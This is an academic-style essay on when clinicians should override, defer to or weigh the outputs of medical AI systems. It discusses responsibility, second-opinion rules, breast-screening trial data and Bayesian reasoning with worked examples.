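The argument from causes is therefore weak for many diagnoses. A dependable correlation between images and clots is enough to tell whether a scan shows a clot. The argument is stronger for treatments, because a recommendation depends on what the treatment would cause, and old records can mislead a system about that, as they did with asthma. Even then, it does not follow that the clinician should win a disagreement. Doctors rightly change their minds because of blood tests, which are not epistemic authorities either. If authority belongs to medicine's method, a clinician who overrides on a hunch doesn't have it. Dr Parker's distrust of anticoagulants also rests partly on a correlation, drawn from only a few bad experiences.

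### What an output leaves out

Someone can consider an AI system the best source of facts and still want a person to make the decision, because the decision also depends on what matters to the patient. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, imagines a patient called Hannah who might think a treatment very bad because it would stop her doing something central to her quality of life, or because her religion rules it out. A conclusion about how to treat her needs premises about her values as well as probabilities. Holm concludes that an output, however accurate, cannot settle the decision by itself.

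Suppose a system correctly predicts that a drug will lower a patient's risk of cancer recurrence from 12% to 8% but has a 30% chance of causing lasting numbness in the fingers. A violinist and a retired accountant could reasonably make different choices given the same prediction.

Holm also describes two views of what a clinician must know before using an output. On what he calls the Validation View, she need only know that the system has passed the kind of tests that drugs and medical devices must pass. On the Explanation View, she also needs an explanation of why the system produced this particular output. Critics of the Explanation View point to heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the output. A heat map doesn't show which features of those parts mattered, so a clinician is likely to assume that the system relied on whatever she sees there. Critics also object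 that such explanations may not show how the system actually reached its output. Holm answers that the ideal gas law also simplifies and still helps people understand how gases behave, though he admits that software explanations have yet to meet the standard of such scientific models.

Holm favours explanations mainly for the reason Bjerring and Busch gave, which is that a clinician and patient have little to deliberate about without the system's reasons. In their example, an opaque system recommends that a cancer patient have both breasts removed, and the clinician cannot tell her why this is better than the alternatives. Holm limits the argument to shared decisions and accepts that in some other cases a clinician may defer to a system simply because tests have shown it to be reliable.

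This is a good argument against letting an output settle a treatment on its own, but a less direct one for giving the clinician the last word, because the values in question are Hannah's. The clinician's job is to find out what Hannah cares about and explain how each option would affect it. The clinician can get this wrong by putting her own preferences in place of the patient's. For example, Dr Parker worries about bleeding, but her patient may be more afraid of the clot.

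Developers could also bring patients' values into the system. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued in 2019 that systems that rank treatments should allow for differences in patients' values rather than build in a single goal, such as living as long as possible. A system that asked Hannah what mattered to her could make a more useful recommendation. Someone would still need to check that the system had her values right, and she might change her mind as she talked the options through. But if the only question is whether a mole is malignant, Hannah's values don't affect the answer, and Holm's argument gives the clinician no reason to prefer her own judgement to the system's.

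### Someone who can answer to the patient

The argument from responsibility applies even if the system has no weaknesses. Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, made it in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. But they think clinicians must weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk of a treatment and take responsibility for the outcome, and that no gain in accuracy would allow AI to do this for them.

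Philosophers and lawyers often call this meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. First, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts around it. Second, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise her own moral responsibility for the results. A doctor who approves outputs without understanding the system does not meet the second condition.

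Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, use two conditions for responsibility that go back to Aristotle. A person must have control over her action and enough understanding of what she is doing and what is likely to follow. The paper applies these conditions to AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London for treating sepsis. It uses 48 features from a patient's record to recommend doses of fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for each four-hour period. When the paper was written, the system's developers had tested it only on old records.

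A doctor using AI Clinician would knowingly make the final choice, but she would not control how the system interpreted the data and could not be sure that it had weighed them as she would. For example, patients lose some fluid in ways that no electronic record captures, so the system might recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged. A doctor might also dismiss a bizarre blood result as a probable laboratory error, while the system might treat it as accurate. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved fully meets the traditional conditions of responsibility for the system's decisions. They want judgments about blame to include the system's developers and safety engineers as well as the doctor.

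Even if someone must be answerable for a decision, it doesn't follow that it must be the clinician at the bedside. A hospital manager who chose a system, had it tested and limited its use could answer for its general results, much as the head of a laboratory answers for automated blood tests. But the manager could not easily explain to Dr Parker's patient why a serious risk of bleeding was worth taking in her case. The argument is therefore strongest for decisions that call for such an explanation. It also assumes that the clinician has a fair chance of noticing when the system is wrong, since otherwise giving the clinician the last word mainly determines whom the patient will blame.

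### What ethical guidance says about overrides

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2021), the World Health Organization calls for people to remain in control of medical decisions and for clinicians to be able to override AI systems. The Montreal Declaration (2018), a set of principles for AI in general, reserves the final decision for a human when someone's life or quality of life is at stake, if time and circumstances permit. The American Medical Association's 2023 principles require human intervention at specified points in a decision, and earlier in the care plan as the potential for harm grows. In the FUTURE-AI guideline (2025), 117 experts from 50 countries ask developers to let users check for errors and overrule predictions when necessary.

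Other professional bodies take a similar position. The college of radiologists in Australia and New Zealand wants specialist doctors to oversee any AI used in treating patients, according to NZ Doctor's *AI used for treatment must have doctor oversight, says College*. Medical Protection (2025), which defends doctors and dentists against claims, has a framework in which a clinician supervises, validates and signs off the outputs. European Union law also requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

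A common objection is that such guidance permits overrides without specifying when a clinician should make one. A doctor could comply with most of it by rejecting every surprising output or by accepting every output after a glance. The physicians in the melanoma study that Wies and colleagues tabulated had the last word throughout, and they both gave up correct diagnoses and rejected correct advice. The American Medical Association's principles go furthest in addressing the objection because they link the timing of a doctor's involvement to the possible harm, but they cover when to look at an output rather than when to reject it.

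A defender can reply that a rule about who decides need not explain how to decide well. Patients have a right to refuse treatment, and nobody thinks this right is meaningless because it comes without a list of good reasons for refusing. The comparison is imperfect, because a patient may refuse for any reason, while a clinician needs one she could defend to the patient. Some philosophers have tried to fill the gap with a rule that sends disagreements to a second clinician.

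### The clinician as a safeguard

In *Clinician in the loop*, a critique in *The BMJ*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) challenge the assumption that a clinician with the last word will catch the system's mistakes. They describe an endocrinologist who finds what she takes to be a harmless cyst on a patient's thyroid ultrasound. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the output, the patient may undergo unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to reassure the patient, document her decision and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool proves right, the delay harms the patient and the doctor may be liable. The extra work and legal risk push her towards the biopsy, whatever she thinks of the evidence.

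They also object more broadly to what health systems ask of clinicians. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the WHO all recommend that clinicians review and approve outputs before anyone acts on them. Toro-Tobon and colleagues say this approach comes from engineering and promises safety while letting hospitals introduce AI quickly. But clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention, and they would now also have to oversee "black box" algorithms and decide how each output fits the patient's medical, cultural and moral circumstances. This makes the clinician the final guarantor of the system's safety and shifts responsibility to her from the developers.

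Clinicians might also have to do this for very different kinds of software. Diagnostic tools in radiology are regulated as medical devices. Hospitals often develop their own emergency department risk scores without regulatory review, and many of the chatbots in primary care are general-purpose products that no medical regulator has assessed. Toro-Tobon and colleagues think these technologies need different forms of governance. They conclude that patients cannot rely on a clinician in the loop as a failsafe.

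*The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*, a review article, points out that doctors make hundreds of decisions a day and mostly lack the technical and statistical training to scrutinise these systems. Generative AI can also produce a fluent explanation that hides a factual error. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may stop looking for errors in a very reliable system because they rarely see one. In the *Lancet* essay *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) call clinician oversight symbolic reassurance and add that a single reviewer is poorly placed to detect harms that fall on particular groups of patients.

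Most of these critics want institutions to take on more of the work. The bladder cancer review recommends multidisciplinary governance committees, continuing audits of the algorithms, a role for users in their design, and clear rules so that front-line doctors don't bear all the liability. Abulibdeh and colleagues want communities to have the authority to suspend harmful systems and the organisations that design and deploy AI to bear more of the liability. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that proposes a minimum standard for oversight. Under that standard, the clinician needs more than the authority to challenge the system's outputs, which is all that a rule giving her the last word supplies. She also needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs and a practical way to intervene.

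These criticisms count more against requiring doctors to review every output than against letting them overrule one. A doctor who is too busy to catch most errors may still notice that a patient is overloaded with fluid, and taking away her power to act on this would make the patient less safe. But the criticisms do weaken the argument from responsibility, because it would be unfair to hold a doctor fully responsible for an error she had no time to find.

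### Checking everything or checking nothing

Habli and colleagues had described the underlying problem six years earlier. They write that the system adds little value if clinicians take the time to form their own opinion about every case, but that clinicians who accept its advice blindly lose the control and understanding that made them responsible. Engineers who want to show that a system is safe face the same dilemma. They have to assess the software and also predict the behaviour of the clinician, who is now part of the system.

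The first half of the dilemma is too strong if the aim is accuracy rather than saving time. In the melanoma study, the physicians diagnosed every lesion themselves before they saw the system's output, so the system saved them no work. But after seeing the output, they had 96 more correct diagnoses than at first. The dilemma is much harder to avoid if a hospital buys a system so that its doctors can see more patients.

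A compromise is to check only some outputs. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes that institutions set risk-based thresholds for when doctors must verify an output. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and a five-minute check catches an error 80% of the time. Checking every output would take about 83 hours and catch 40 errors. Checking only the 200 that seem riskiest, which in this example include 35 of the errors, would take about 17 hours and catch 28.

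| | Check all 1,000 | Check the riskiest 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 83 hours | 17 hours |
| Errors caught | 40 | 28 |
| Errors missed | 10 | 22 |

The second policy saves about 66 hours and misses 12 more errors. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm those errors do and how the doctors use the time. Selective checking might also help doctors stay alert, since more than one in six of the outputs they see is wrong, compared with one in 20 overall. But the policy works only if the hospital can tell in advance which outputs are risky, and a high-confidence mistake about an ordinary-looking patient may never reach a doctor.

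The legal scholar Nicholson Price accepts a limited role for clinicians for now. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), he observes that much of governing medical AI falls to the individual provider. According to the Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he proposes that while clinicians remain in the loop, hospitals and regulators should give them clear, limited tasks and support them with training and continued monitoring. In the longer term, he wants regulators to evaluate some systems as tools that can work without constant supervision.

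Price's longer-term plan would matter most where doctors are scarce. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that in many poorer countries clinicians have so many patients that constant oversight is unrealistic and may even add to the risk. A clinic there could still let its doctors overrule any output they examined. The clinic and the developer would have to answer to the patient for outputs that no doctor had time to examine.

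## Calling in a second clinician when the first disagrees with the system

Two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis can talk it through, but a doctor cannot do this with an AI system. Kempt and Nagel (2021) base their "rule of disagreement" on this difference in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*. Under the rule, the physician in charge must get a second opinion from another physician if the AI's diagnosis contradicts hers, but she doesn't need to do anything more if the two diagnoses match.

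### Why Kempt and Nagel want another physician

Kempt and Nagel begin with second opinions between doctors. A patient or doctor may ask for one, or an institution may require it, as in German breast cancer screening. They assume the second doctor studies the evidence as carefully as the first, so the two opinions deserve equal weight. If the opinions conflict, the physician in charge should become less confident and may not dismiss her colleague's view without justification.

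The two doctors can then exchange reasons. One may point out a finding the other overlooked, or they may realise they need another test. They also share moral responsibility for the diagnosis, although the law usually holds the doctor in charge liable.

An opaque system can do neither of these things. Its output stays the same whatever reasons the physician gives. If she could adjust the system's settings, she might keep changing them until she got the answer she expected. Kempt and Nagel doubt that software explanations solve this, because the physician still has to supply the medical reasons herself.

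A physician who disagrees with the system must either rely on a diagnosis she cannot confirm or reject it without being able to explain where the system went wrong. She is responsible for the result either way. A second physician can discuss the case with her and share that responsibility.

Kempt and Nagel compare a system that disagrees with the physician to a colleague who gives a dissenting opinion and dies before anyone can discuss it. They think the physician in charge could not simply adopt the diagnosis, however good the colleague's record, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. The comparison supports asking a second clinician, but it also shows that an opinion can remain good evidence when its author can't defend it.

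Another published reply to Kempt and Nagel questions whether doctors who request second opinions exchange reasons. A general practitioner who sends a scan to a specialist may just accept the report, as she would accept an AI system's output. Kempt and Nagel could answer that she can still call the specialist and ask for reasons, which matters most when something looks wrong.

The rule also treats the system in two ways that are in tension. Kempt and Nagel count a matching output as confirming evidence, like a result from any other reliable tool. But then a contradictory output could also be ordinary evidence, and doctors don't call a colleague every time a blood test surprises them. Kempt and Nagel reply that medicine treats second opinions as the judgments of equals. That fairly describes human second opinions, but they themselves deny that the system is the doctor's equal.

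### Mistakes, malfunctions and meaningful disagreements

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, distinguish kinds of conflict with the example of a physician who uses an AI system for second opinions on breast cancer. For the first patient, the physician copies down the wrong treatment history and plans a first-time treatment, while the system uses the correct history. For the second, the system misreads the images and reports very late-stage cancer in a patient with no complaints. For the third, the physician finds no cancer but the system reports early cancer, and the physician can see how it might have reached that result.

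If the physician has made a mistake or the system has malfunctioned, finding the error settles the conflict. Kempt and colleagues call the conflict a meaningful disagreement when both diagnoses are reasonable and the physician can make sense of the system's. They then let her decide between the two herself and speak of her "prerogative to be wrong", but she needs adequate reasons for rejecting the system's diagnosis.

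Checking for simple errors first is sensible, since it may take a few minutes and make a second opinion unnecessary. But the three patients are easy to sort only because we know from the example who was mistaken. A physician who doesn't understand an output may be looking at a malfunction, or at a correct result based on a pattern that doctors don't recognize. If she treats every puzzling output as a malfunction, she will lose some of the system's most useful results. The original rule avoids this by requiring her to consult a colleague whether or not the output seems reasonable to her.

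But the original rule has to specify what counts as a contradiction. "Melanoma" plainly contradicts "harmless mole". It is less clear whether a 12% risk contradicts a doctor who would have guessed 5%, or whether a ranked list contradicts her if her diagnosis comes third. In their introduction, Kempt and Nagel refer to outputs that deviate "too far" from the doctor's opinion, without saying how far that is.

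### Whether agreement needs a second doctor too

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that the rule requires too little when doctor and system agree. Two doctors can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and they find this out by comparing their reasons. A doctor who treats a system's output as confirmation should also be able to explain why it confirms her diagnosis, but the system's opacity prevents this as much as it prevents her from explaining a disagreement. If opacity makes a second physician necessary when doctor and system disagree, it also makes one necessary when they agree.

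Every patient would then need two doctors as well as the system, and diagnosis would take longer than it did before AI. Jongsma and Sand regard this as a strong reason to reject the rule. They suggest making systems easier to interpret and training doctors to watch for signs that a system is becoming less accurate.

*AI and XAI second opinion* argues that the dispute depends on how common and how harmful false confirmation is, where the AI agrees with a physician's wrong diagnosis. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, Rosenbacke (2025) asked eleven physicians to diagnose recurrent ear infections in children, first alone and then with AI. They made 330 diagnoses, and false confirmations accounted for more than two-thirds of all errors. The share was smaller in the melanoma readings that Wies and colleagues tabulated, at 131 of 413 final errors (32%). A rule that calls in a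 second clinician only when the first disagrees with the AI would have sent none of these 131 cases to another doctor, because the first clinician and the AI agreed.

The melanoma figures also suggest the best reply to Jongsma and Sand. The physician was wrong at first in 71% of the disagreements but in only 15% of the agreements. Even if agreement and disagreement call for the same justification, a second doctor with limited time will usually find more errors among the disagreements. A hospital could also send her a random sample of the agreements to learn how often doctor and system make the same mistake, and for which patients she should check every agreement.

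Both sides need the physician to make a diagnosis before she sees the output, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend. If she looks at the output first, she may adopt it without noticing, and the disagreement that should have led to a second opinion never appears. Kempt and colleagues expect some pressure on doctors to look at the output first, because they can then avoid conflict with it.

### Delay and a third proposal

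Pozzi and colleagues extend the rule to treatment and apply it to Dr Parker. Her patient may come to harm while she waits for a colleague, because an embolism needs prompt treatment. The colleague may also prefer a third treatment, such as drugs that dissolve the clot. The two doctors can discuss their own proposals, but this does not settle their disagreement with PE-TER. Pozzi and colleagues add that the second doctor has human limits and biases too.

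How serious the delay is depends on the setting. Dr Parker might reach a colleague by phone within minutes, and a hospital could set a time limit after which she decides alone. The rule would be harder to follow in sepsis. AI Clinician, the system Habli and colleagues discuss, recommends new doses for every four-hour period, so a doctor who often disagreed with it would need to call a colleague several times a day.

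The second doctor can't always settle the matter by taking a side, because they may propose a third treatment. That can improve the decision, as it would if a short course of anticoagulants were best for this patient. Kempt and Nagel wrote their rule for diagnosis, where the question is often whether the patient has a particular disease and a second doctor has to agree with one side or the other.

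The rule saves doctors' time only if it replaces second opinions they would otherwise have given. In a clinic where doctors rarely ask for second opinions, it adds work. Kempt and Nagel also concede that it doesn't help places without enough doctors. They think the need for some diagnosis in those places outweighs their concerns about responsibility.

### What a second doctor adds to accuracy

Suppose again that the system is right about 90% of patients and each doctor about 80%, with independent errors. The first doctor and the system disagree about 260 of 1,000 patients. If a second doctor settles those cases with 80% accuracy, she gets 208 right. The first doctor and the system are both right about another 720 patients, so the total is 928 correct diagnoses, compared with 900 for always following the system.

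Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give the general formula. If *d* is the accuracy of each doctor and *s* that of the system, then:

share correct = *ds* + *d*(1 − *s*)*d* + (1 − *d*)*sd*

The first term covers patients whom the first doctor and the system both judge correctly. The other two cover patients whom only one of them judges correctly and the second doctor sides with the correct one. In practice, the second doctor will probably be right in less than 80% of disputed cases, because they tend to be hard. In this example, she has to be right in more than 69% of them to do better than the system alone.

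Berger and colleagues tested this arrangement on ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human judgments. Four were medical, two on skin cancer and two on colonoscopy, and the rest covered tasks such as spotting fake videos. They paired people who had judged the same case without AI. If the first person's answer matched the AI's, they used that answer, and if not, they used the second person's. They compared the results with those of people who saw the AI's advice and made the final decision themselves.

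Adding a second person improved accuracy in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). Between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person, depending on the dataset.

On average, the AI was right and the first person wrong in 21 of every 100 cases, and the reverse was true in 13. The next table applies Berger and colleagues' average rates to these 34 disagreements.

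| Who settles the disagreement | Correct when the AI was right (21) | Correct when the AI was wrong (13) | Total correct (34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A second person, without seeing it | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| Nobody: the AI's answer stands | 21.0 | 0 | 21.0 |

People who had already given an answer mostly kept it, whether or not the AI was right. A second person, with no earlier answer to defend, agreed with a correct AI twice as often but also agreed more often with an incorrect one. On these averages, the second person was much more accurate than the first and about as accurate as the AI. This supports the rule over leaving the decision to the first doctor, but gives little reason to prefer the rule to deferring to the AI on grounds of accuracy.

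The comparison does not directly test Kempt and Nagel's rule, because their argument depends on the two clinicians exchanging reasons, and in this study the second person never spoke to the first. A conversation might catch more errors, or a confident first doctor might persuade the second to repeat her mistake. The results also depended heavily on the second person's accuracy. The arrangement beat AI advice by 5.6 to 17 points when she was among the most accurate third, but did slightly worse than AI advice when she was among the least accurate third. A hospital that adopts the rule should therefore give disputed cases to its best diagnosticians.

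### Breast screening

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. If an AI system replaces one of them, cases on which the system and the remaining radiologist disagree go to a consensus discussion between radiologists. This is close to the rule of disagreement, but differs from designs that show the system's alarm only after a radiologist has called the image normal.

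The ScreenTrustCAD study, which Dembrower and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2023, tested the arrangement at a hospital in Stockholm. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a woman's mammograms, a consensus discussion determined whether she was recalled for further tests. The researchers could work out how many cancers would have been detected with each combination of readers.

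| Readers | Cancers detected |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 |
| The AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 |

One radiologist with the AI detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%). This is good evidence that replacing one radiologist with the AI did not reduce detection, and weaker evidence that it increased detection.

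The table also gives a partial count of the false confirmations. Reading by all three led to 269 detected cancers, eight more than reading by one radiologist and the AI. In those eight women, the radiologist and the AI both missed the cancer, and only the other radiologist flagged it. To find them, she had to read about 50,000 mammograms that the first two readers had both called normal, which is roughly how many someone would have to read to check every agreement. The true number of false confirmations is higher, because the study could not count cancers that all three readers missed.

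The consensus discussion could also dismiss a correct alarm. In a later analysis of the same study, the radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women only the AI had flagged and 14.2% of those only one radiologist had flagged. But 22% of the recalled women in the AI group had cancer, compared with 3.4% in the radiologist group.

The radiologists may have been good at picking out the few AI alarms that were correct. They may also have required stronger signs of cancer when the alarm came from the AI, in which case they probably sent some women with cancer home. Recall figures alone cannot show whether this happened, because women who are not recalled have no further tests. Researchers have to follow these women at least until their next screening to count the cancers among them.

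For every 1,000 women whom only the AI flagged, the radiologists recalled 46 after discussion and found about ten cancers. If they had recalled these women at the same rate as women flagged by one radiologist, they would have recalled 96 more. Those extra recalls would need to find only three or four cancers to detect cancer as often as the recalls of women flagged by one radiologist.

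## Treating the output as one piece of evidence

When a blood test result surprises a doctor, she usually considers how often the test is wrong and what else she knows about the patient, and adjusts her opinion accordingly. Several philosophers think she should treat the output of a medical AI system in the same way. She would then have to decide how much the output should change her opinion, rather than choose between her own judgment and the system's.

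### Adding the output to other reasons

Lange calls his version the total evidence view. If a system qualifies as an epistemic authority, its output is a contributory reason, so the clinician weighs it alongside her other reasons instead of letting it replace them. It can still outweigh the rest. Lange thinks she should defer by default and reconsider if the question lies outside the domain in which researchers validated the system, if there is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same error, if a comparably reliable person or system reaches a different conclusion, or if she has reasons that its output plausibly doesn't reflect.

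The dermatologist whose system classifies an even-looking mole as a melanoma might reconsider if the developers had few images of skin like this patient's, if the system had a history of false alarms on scars, or if a second system with an equally good record classified the mole as benign. She might also reconsider if the patient's photographs showed that the mole had not changed in thirty years.

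This is more deferential than the name suggests. If none of the four exceptions applies, the clinician does exactly what she would do under the replacement view. The main difference is that she has to keep looking for exceptions. Lange thinks the search will help her keep her skills. Lange also thinks it gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral responsibility, since somebody has to notice when an exception applies. Both benefits disappear if exceptions are so rare that she stops looking.

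As a system becomes more accurate, other evidence should outweigh its output less often. Suppose a system has a sensitivity and specificity of 98%, and the patient has a 50% chance of having the disease before the scan. A positive output raises the probability to 98%. To bring it below 50%, the clinician would need a finding more than 49 times as common in patients without the disease as in patients with it. Few findings are that strong, so a clinician who weighs all the evidence correctly will nearly always agree with the system.

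A few facts are strong enough to outweigh the output. A patient who had their appendix removed years ago almost certainly doesn't have appendicitis, however good the system that flags it. Philosophers call such a fact a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence against the conclusion. If the clinician discovers that the scan belongs to another patient, she has an undercutting defeater, which removes her reason to believe the output but gives her no reason to think the patient is healthy.

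A person who simply averages her opinion with that of a better source is often less accurate than if she had adopted the source's opinion. Defenders of replacement argue that the same is true of any compromise, but the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who weighs evidence correctly cannot expect to make worse decisions by considering more of it, as long as it costs nothing to obtain. The proof doesn't help clinicians who weigh the evidence badly, as many do.

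Lange expects few current systems to qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks on its reliability and some way for users to detect the exceptions. He thinks narrow imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical tests come closest. PE-TER performs only about as well as human clinicians, so it is probably not an authority for Dr Parker. She has no default to follow and has to work out how much weight to give its recommendation.

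### When a clinician may believe an opaque output

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that a clinician can have good grounds for believing an output without knowing how the system produced it. They defend computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek had developed for computer simulations. On this view, people are justified in believing a system's results if the system is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. More formally, a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system whose earlier results were trustworthy by luck.

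Durán and Jongsma imagine an opaque system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff can believe that a dose is right because dose-AI is reliable, and there are four kinds of evidence, or reliability indicators, that it is:

- Verification and validation: developers compare the system's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis: researchers check whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact, for example of a poor simplification.
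- A history of successful and unsuccessful use.
- Expert knowledge: specialists evaluate the system and its results.

Durán and Jongsma consider expert knowledge especially important in medicine. They also warn that a system's reliability can vary between hospitals, as it did for the cancer system Watson for Oncology between a New York cancer centre and a hospital in Copenhagen.

They don't think software explanations can replace these indicators. If a second program produces a heat map or decision tree to show how dose-AI reached its answer, the doctor has to trust that program, which may be as opaque as dose-AI. A third program that explained the second would raise the same problem.

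However, expert approval can be weak evidence. Kaul and Khurshid discuss 5,105 yes-or-no judgments on which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians all agreed 66.2% of the time. Even if every unanimous answer was correct, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 66.2% to 100%, depending on how often it was right about the rest. Evidence of the correct answers could narrow that range in a way that agreement with experts can't.

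Durán and Jongsma argue that having good reason to believe a result does not by itself justify a doctor in acting on it. Two doctors can accept the same prediction of sepsis in a newborn and still disagree about whether to give antibiotics. Doctors and patients can also have different priorities, and medicine has no agreed answer to how much risk is acceptable. Durán and Jongsma therefore want systems to rank several suitable treatments instead of naming only the most effective one, and want patients to hear about the risks and side effects of each.

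### Objections to computational reliabilism

In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) agree that belief and action need separate justifications but doubt that anyone can keep them apart in practice. A diagnostic system may contain an assumption about what counts as a normal body. A system that recommends chemotherapy may contain judgments about how much pain a longer life is worth. If the system is opaque, patient and clinician can't discover or discuss those judgments, which may undermine informed consent. A ranked list of treatments doesn't fully solve this, because someone still has to choose the ranking criteria.

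A system can also become less reliable over time. Véliz and colleagues imagine one that assesses the severity of cancer and correctly learns that patients from a postcode near a toxic factory tend to have more serious disease, so it reports severe cancer when their scans are ambiguous. The factory closes, and five years later the system is exaggerating the severity of these patients' cancers. Surgeons may then remove tumours that would never have caused harm, and each case will look like a success because the surgeon found a tumour and the patient survived.

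Véliz and colleagues say that the reliability indicators cannot reveal this kind of overtreatment and that only randomised trials can. The claim about trials is slightly too strong, because population statistics sometimes reveal it too. In South Korea, diagnoses of thyroid cancer rose about fifteenfold between 1993 and 2011 while deaths from it hardly changed, which suggested that doctors were finding many harmless tumours. But a hospital that waited for such a pattern would have overtreated patients for years by the time it appeared.

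They also worry that clinicians will trust opaque systems too much, and suggest that transparency might offer some protection. They point to an apparent contradiction in Durán and Jongsma, who say that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency but elsewhere call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, answer that trust comes in degrees, depending on which indicators a system satisfies and how well. They leave the list of indicators open to additions, such as measures of the uncertainty of a system's output. They agree that physicians need some skills of their own. Physicians should be able to judge whether an output is reasonable, understand the input data and its quality, and notice if their own abilities are declining, but they don't need to become programmers.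 Durán and Jongsma repeat that computational reliabilism doesn't require anyone to examine the algorithm's inner workings, but they don't explain the sentence that called transparency necessary.

The open list of indicators is a fair answer to the factory example, because a hospital could add regular retesting or a randomised trial to it. It is less helpful to a clinician who has to weigh an output today. Durán and Jongsma admit that they haven't ranked the indicators, so the clinician can't tell how much to trust a system with a long record of success but poor robustness. They also accept that how much weight an output should have in treatment decisions is still an open question.

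*Critical Engagement* (Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu, 2025) defends transparency on different grounds. It calls for developers to design systems whose recommendations clinicians can understand and engage with critically. To weigh an output, a clinician does need some of the information such a design would provide, particularly which facts the system used. Otherwise, she can't tell which of her own facts the output already reflects.

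### Combining an alarm with a bedside finding

Suppose a system reads chest X-rays for pneumonia with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. It flags a patient, and about 10% of patients like this one have pneumonia. The clinician can combine these figures with Bayes' rule, which is simplest in the form of odds:

odds after a finding = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of sick patients who have the finding divided by the share of healthy patients who have it. For the alarm, it is 90% divided by 10%, or 9. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The alarm multiplies those odds by 9, which makes them 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%.

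The clinician then finds that the patient has no fever. Suppose 24% of patients with pneumonia have no fever, compared with 80% of those without pneumonia. The likelihood ratio is 0.3, so the odds fall from 1 to 0.3, and the probability is 0.3 / 1.3, or about 23%. The same calculation for 10,000 patients looks like this:

| | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
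| All patients | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Alarm | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| Alarm and no fever | 216 | 720 | 23% |

This is a problem for a simple reading of computational reliabilism. The system is reliable in that it is right about most patients, but half of its alarms are false.

The example also shows how a clinician can act against an output without dismissing it. If she had known only that the patient had no fever, she would have put the probability of pneumonia at about 3%. The alarm raised it to 23%. She may decide that this is too low for antibiotics but high enough to see the patient again tomorrow.

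The calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the patient has pneumonia. Among patients with pneumonia, for instance, those without fever must be as likely to trigger the alarm as those with it. That may not be quite true, because mild pneumonia might cause both less fever and fainter shadows on the X-ray.

### Counting the same fact twice

Suppose a different system uses both the X-ray and the patient's temperature, and reports a 50% risk of pneumonia. If the score is well calibrated for patients with this combination of findings, it already takes the lack of fever into account, and the correct probability is 50%. A clinician who multiplies the odds by 0.3 again counts the lack of fever twice, gets 23%, and may fail to treat a patient who needs treatment.

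A clinician can also count evidence twice when it is already part of her starting estimate. Perhaps she began at 27%, took the patient's temperature, found no fever and lowered her estimate to 10%. The alarm from the X-ray system then raises it to 50%. If she now lowers it again because the patient has no fever, she has counted that finding twice.

A yes-or-no alarm from a system that uses temperature is harder to interpret than a risk score. Flagged patients without fever may be less likely to have pneumonia than other flagged patients, or more likely, since their X-rays must have looked suspicious enough to trigger the alarm without a raised temperature. The clinician would need the system's track record for patients without fever to know which.

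Risk scores also reflect how common the disease was among the patients the developers studied. If 10% of those patients had pneumonia, a score of 50% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. In a clinic where only 2% of patients have pneumonia, the same evidence gives a probability of about 16%, provided the disease looks the same in both places. A clinician there who accepts the 50% score would overestimate the risk about threefold.

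In their dispute with Lange, the defenders of replacement are mostly right about the mole's colour and border, because the dermatologist's own reading of them is useful only if it catches errors that the system tends to make. But she should take the thirty-year-old photographs into account, because the system never received them.

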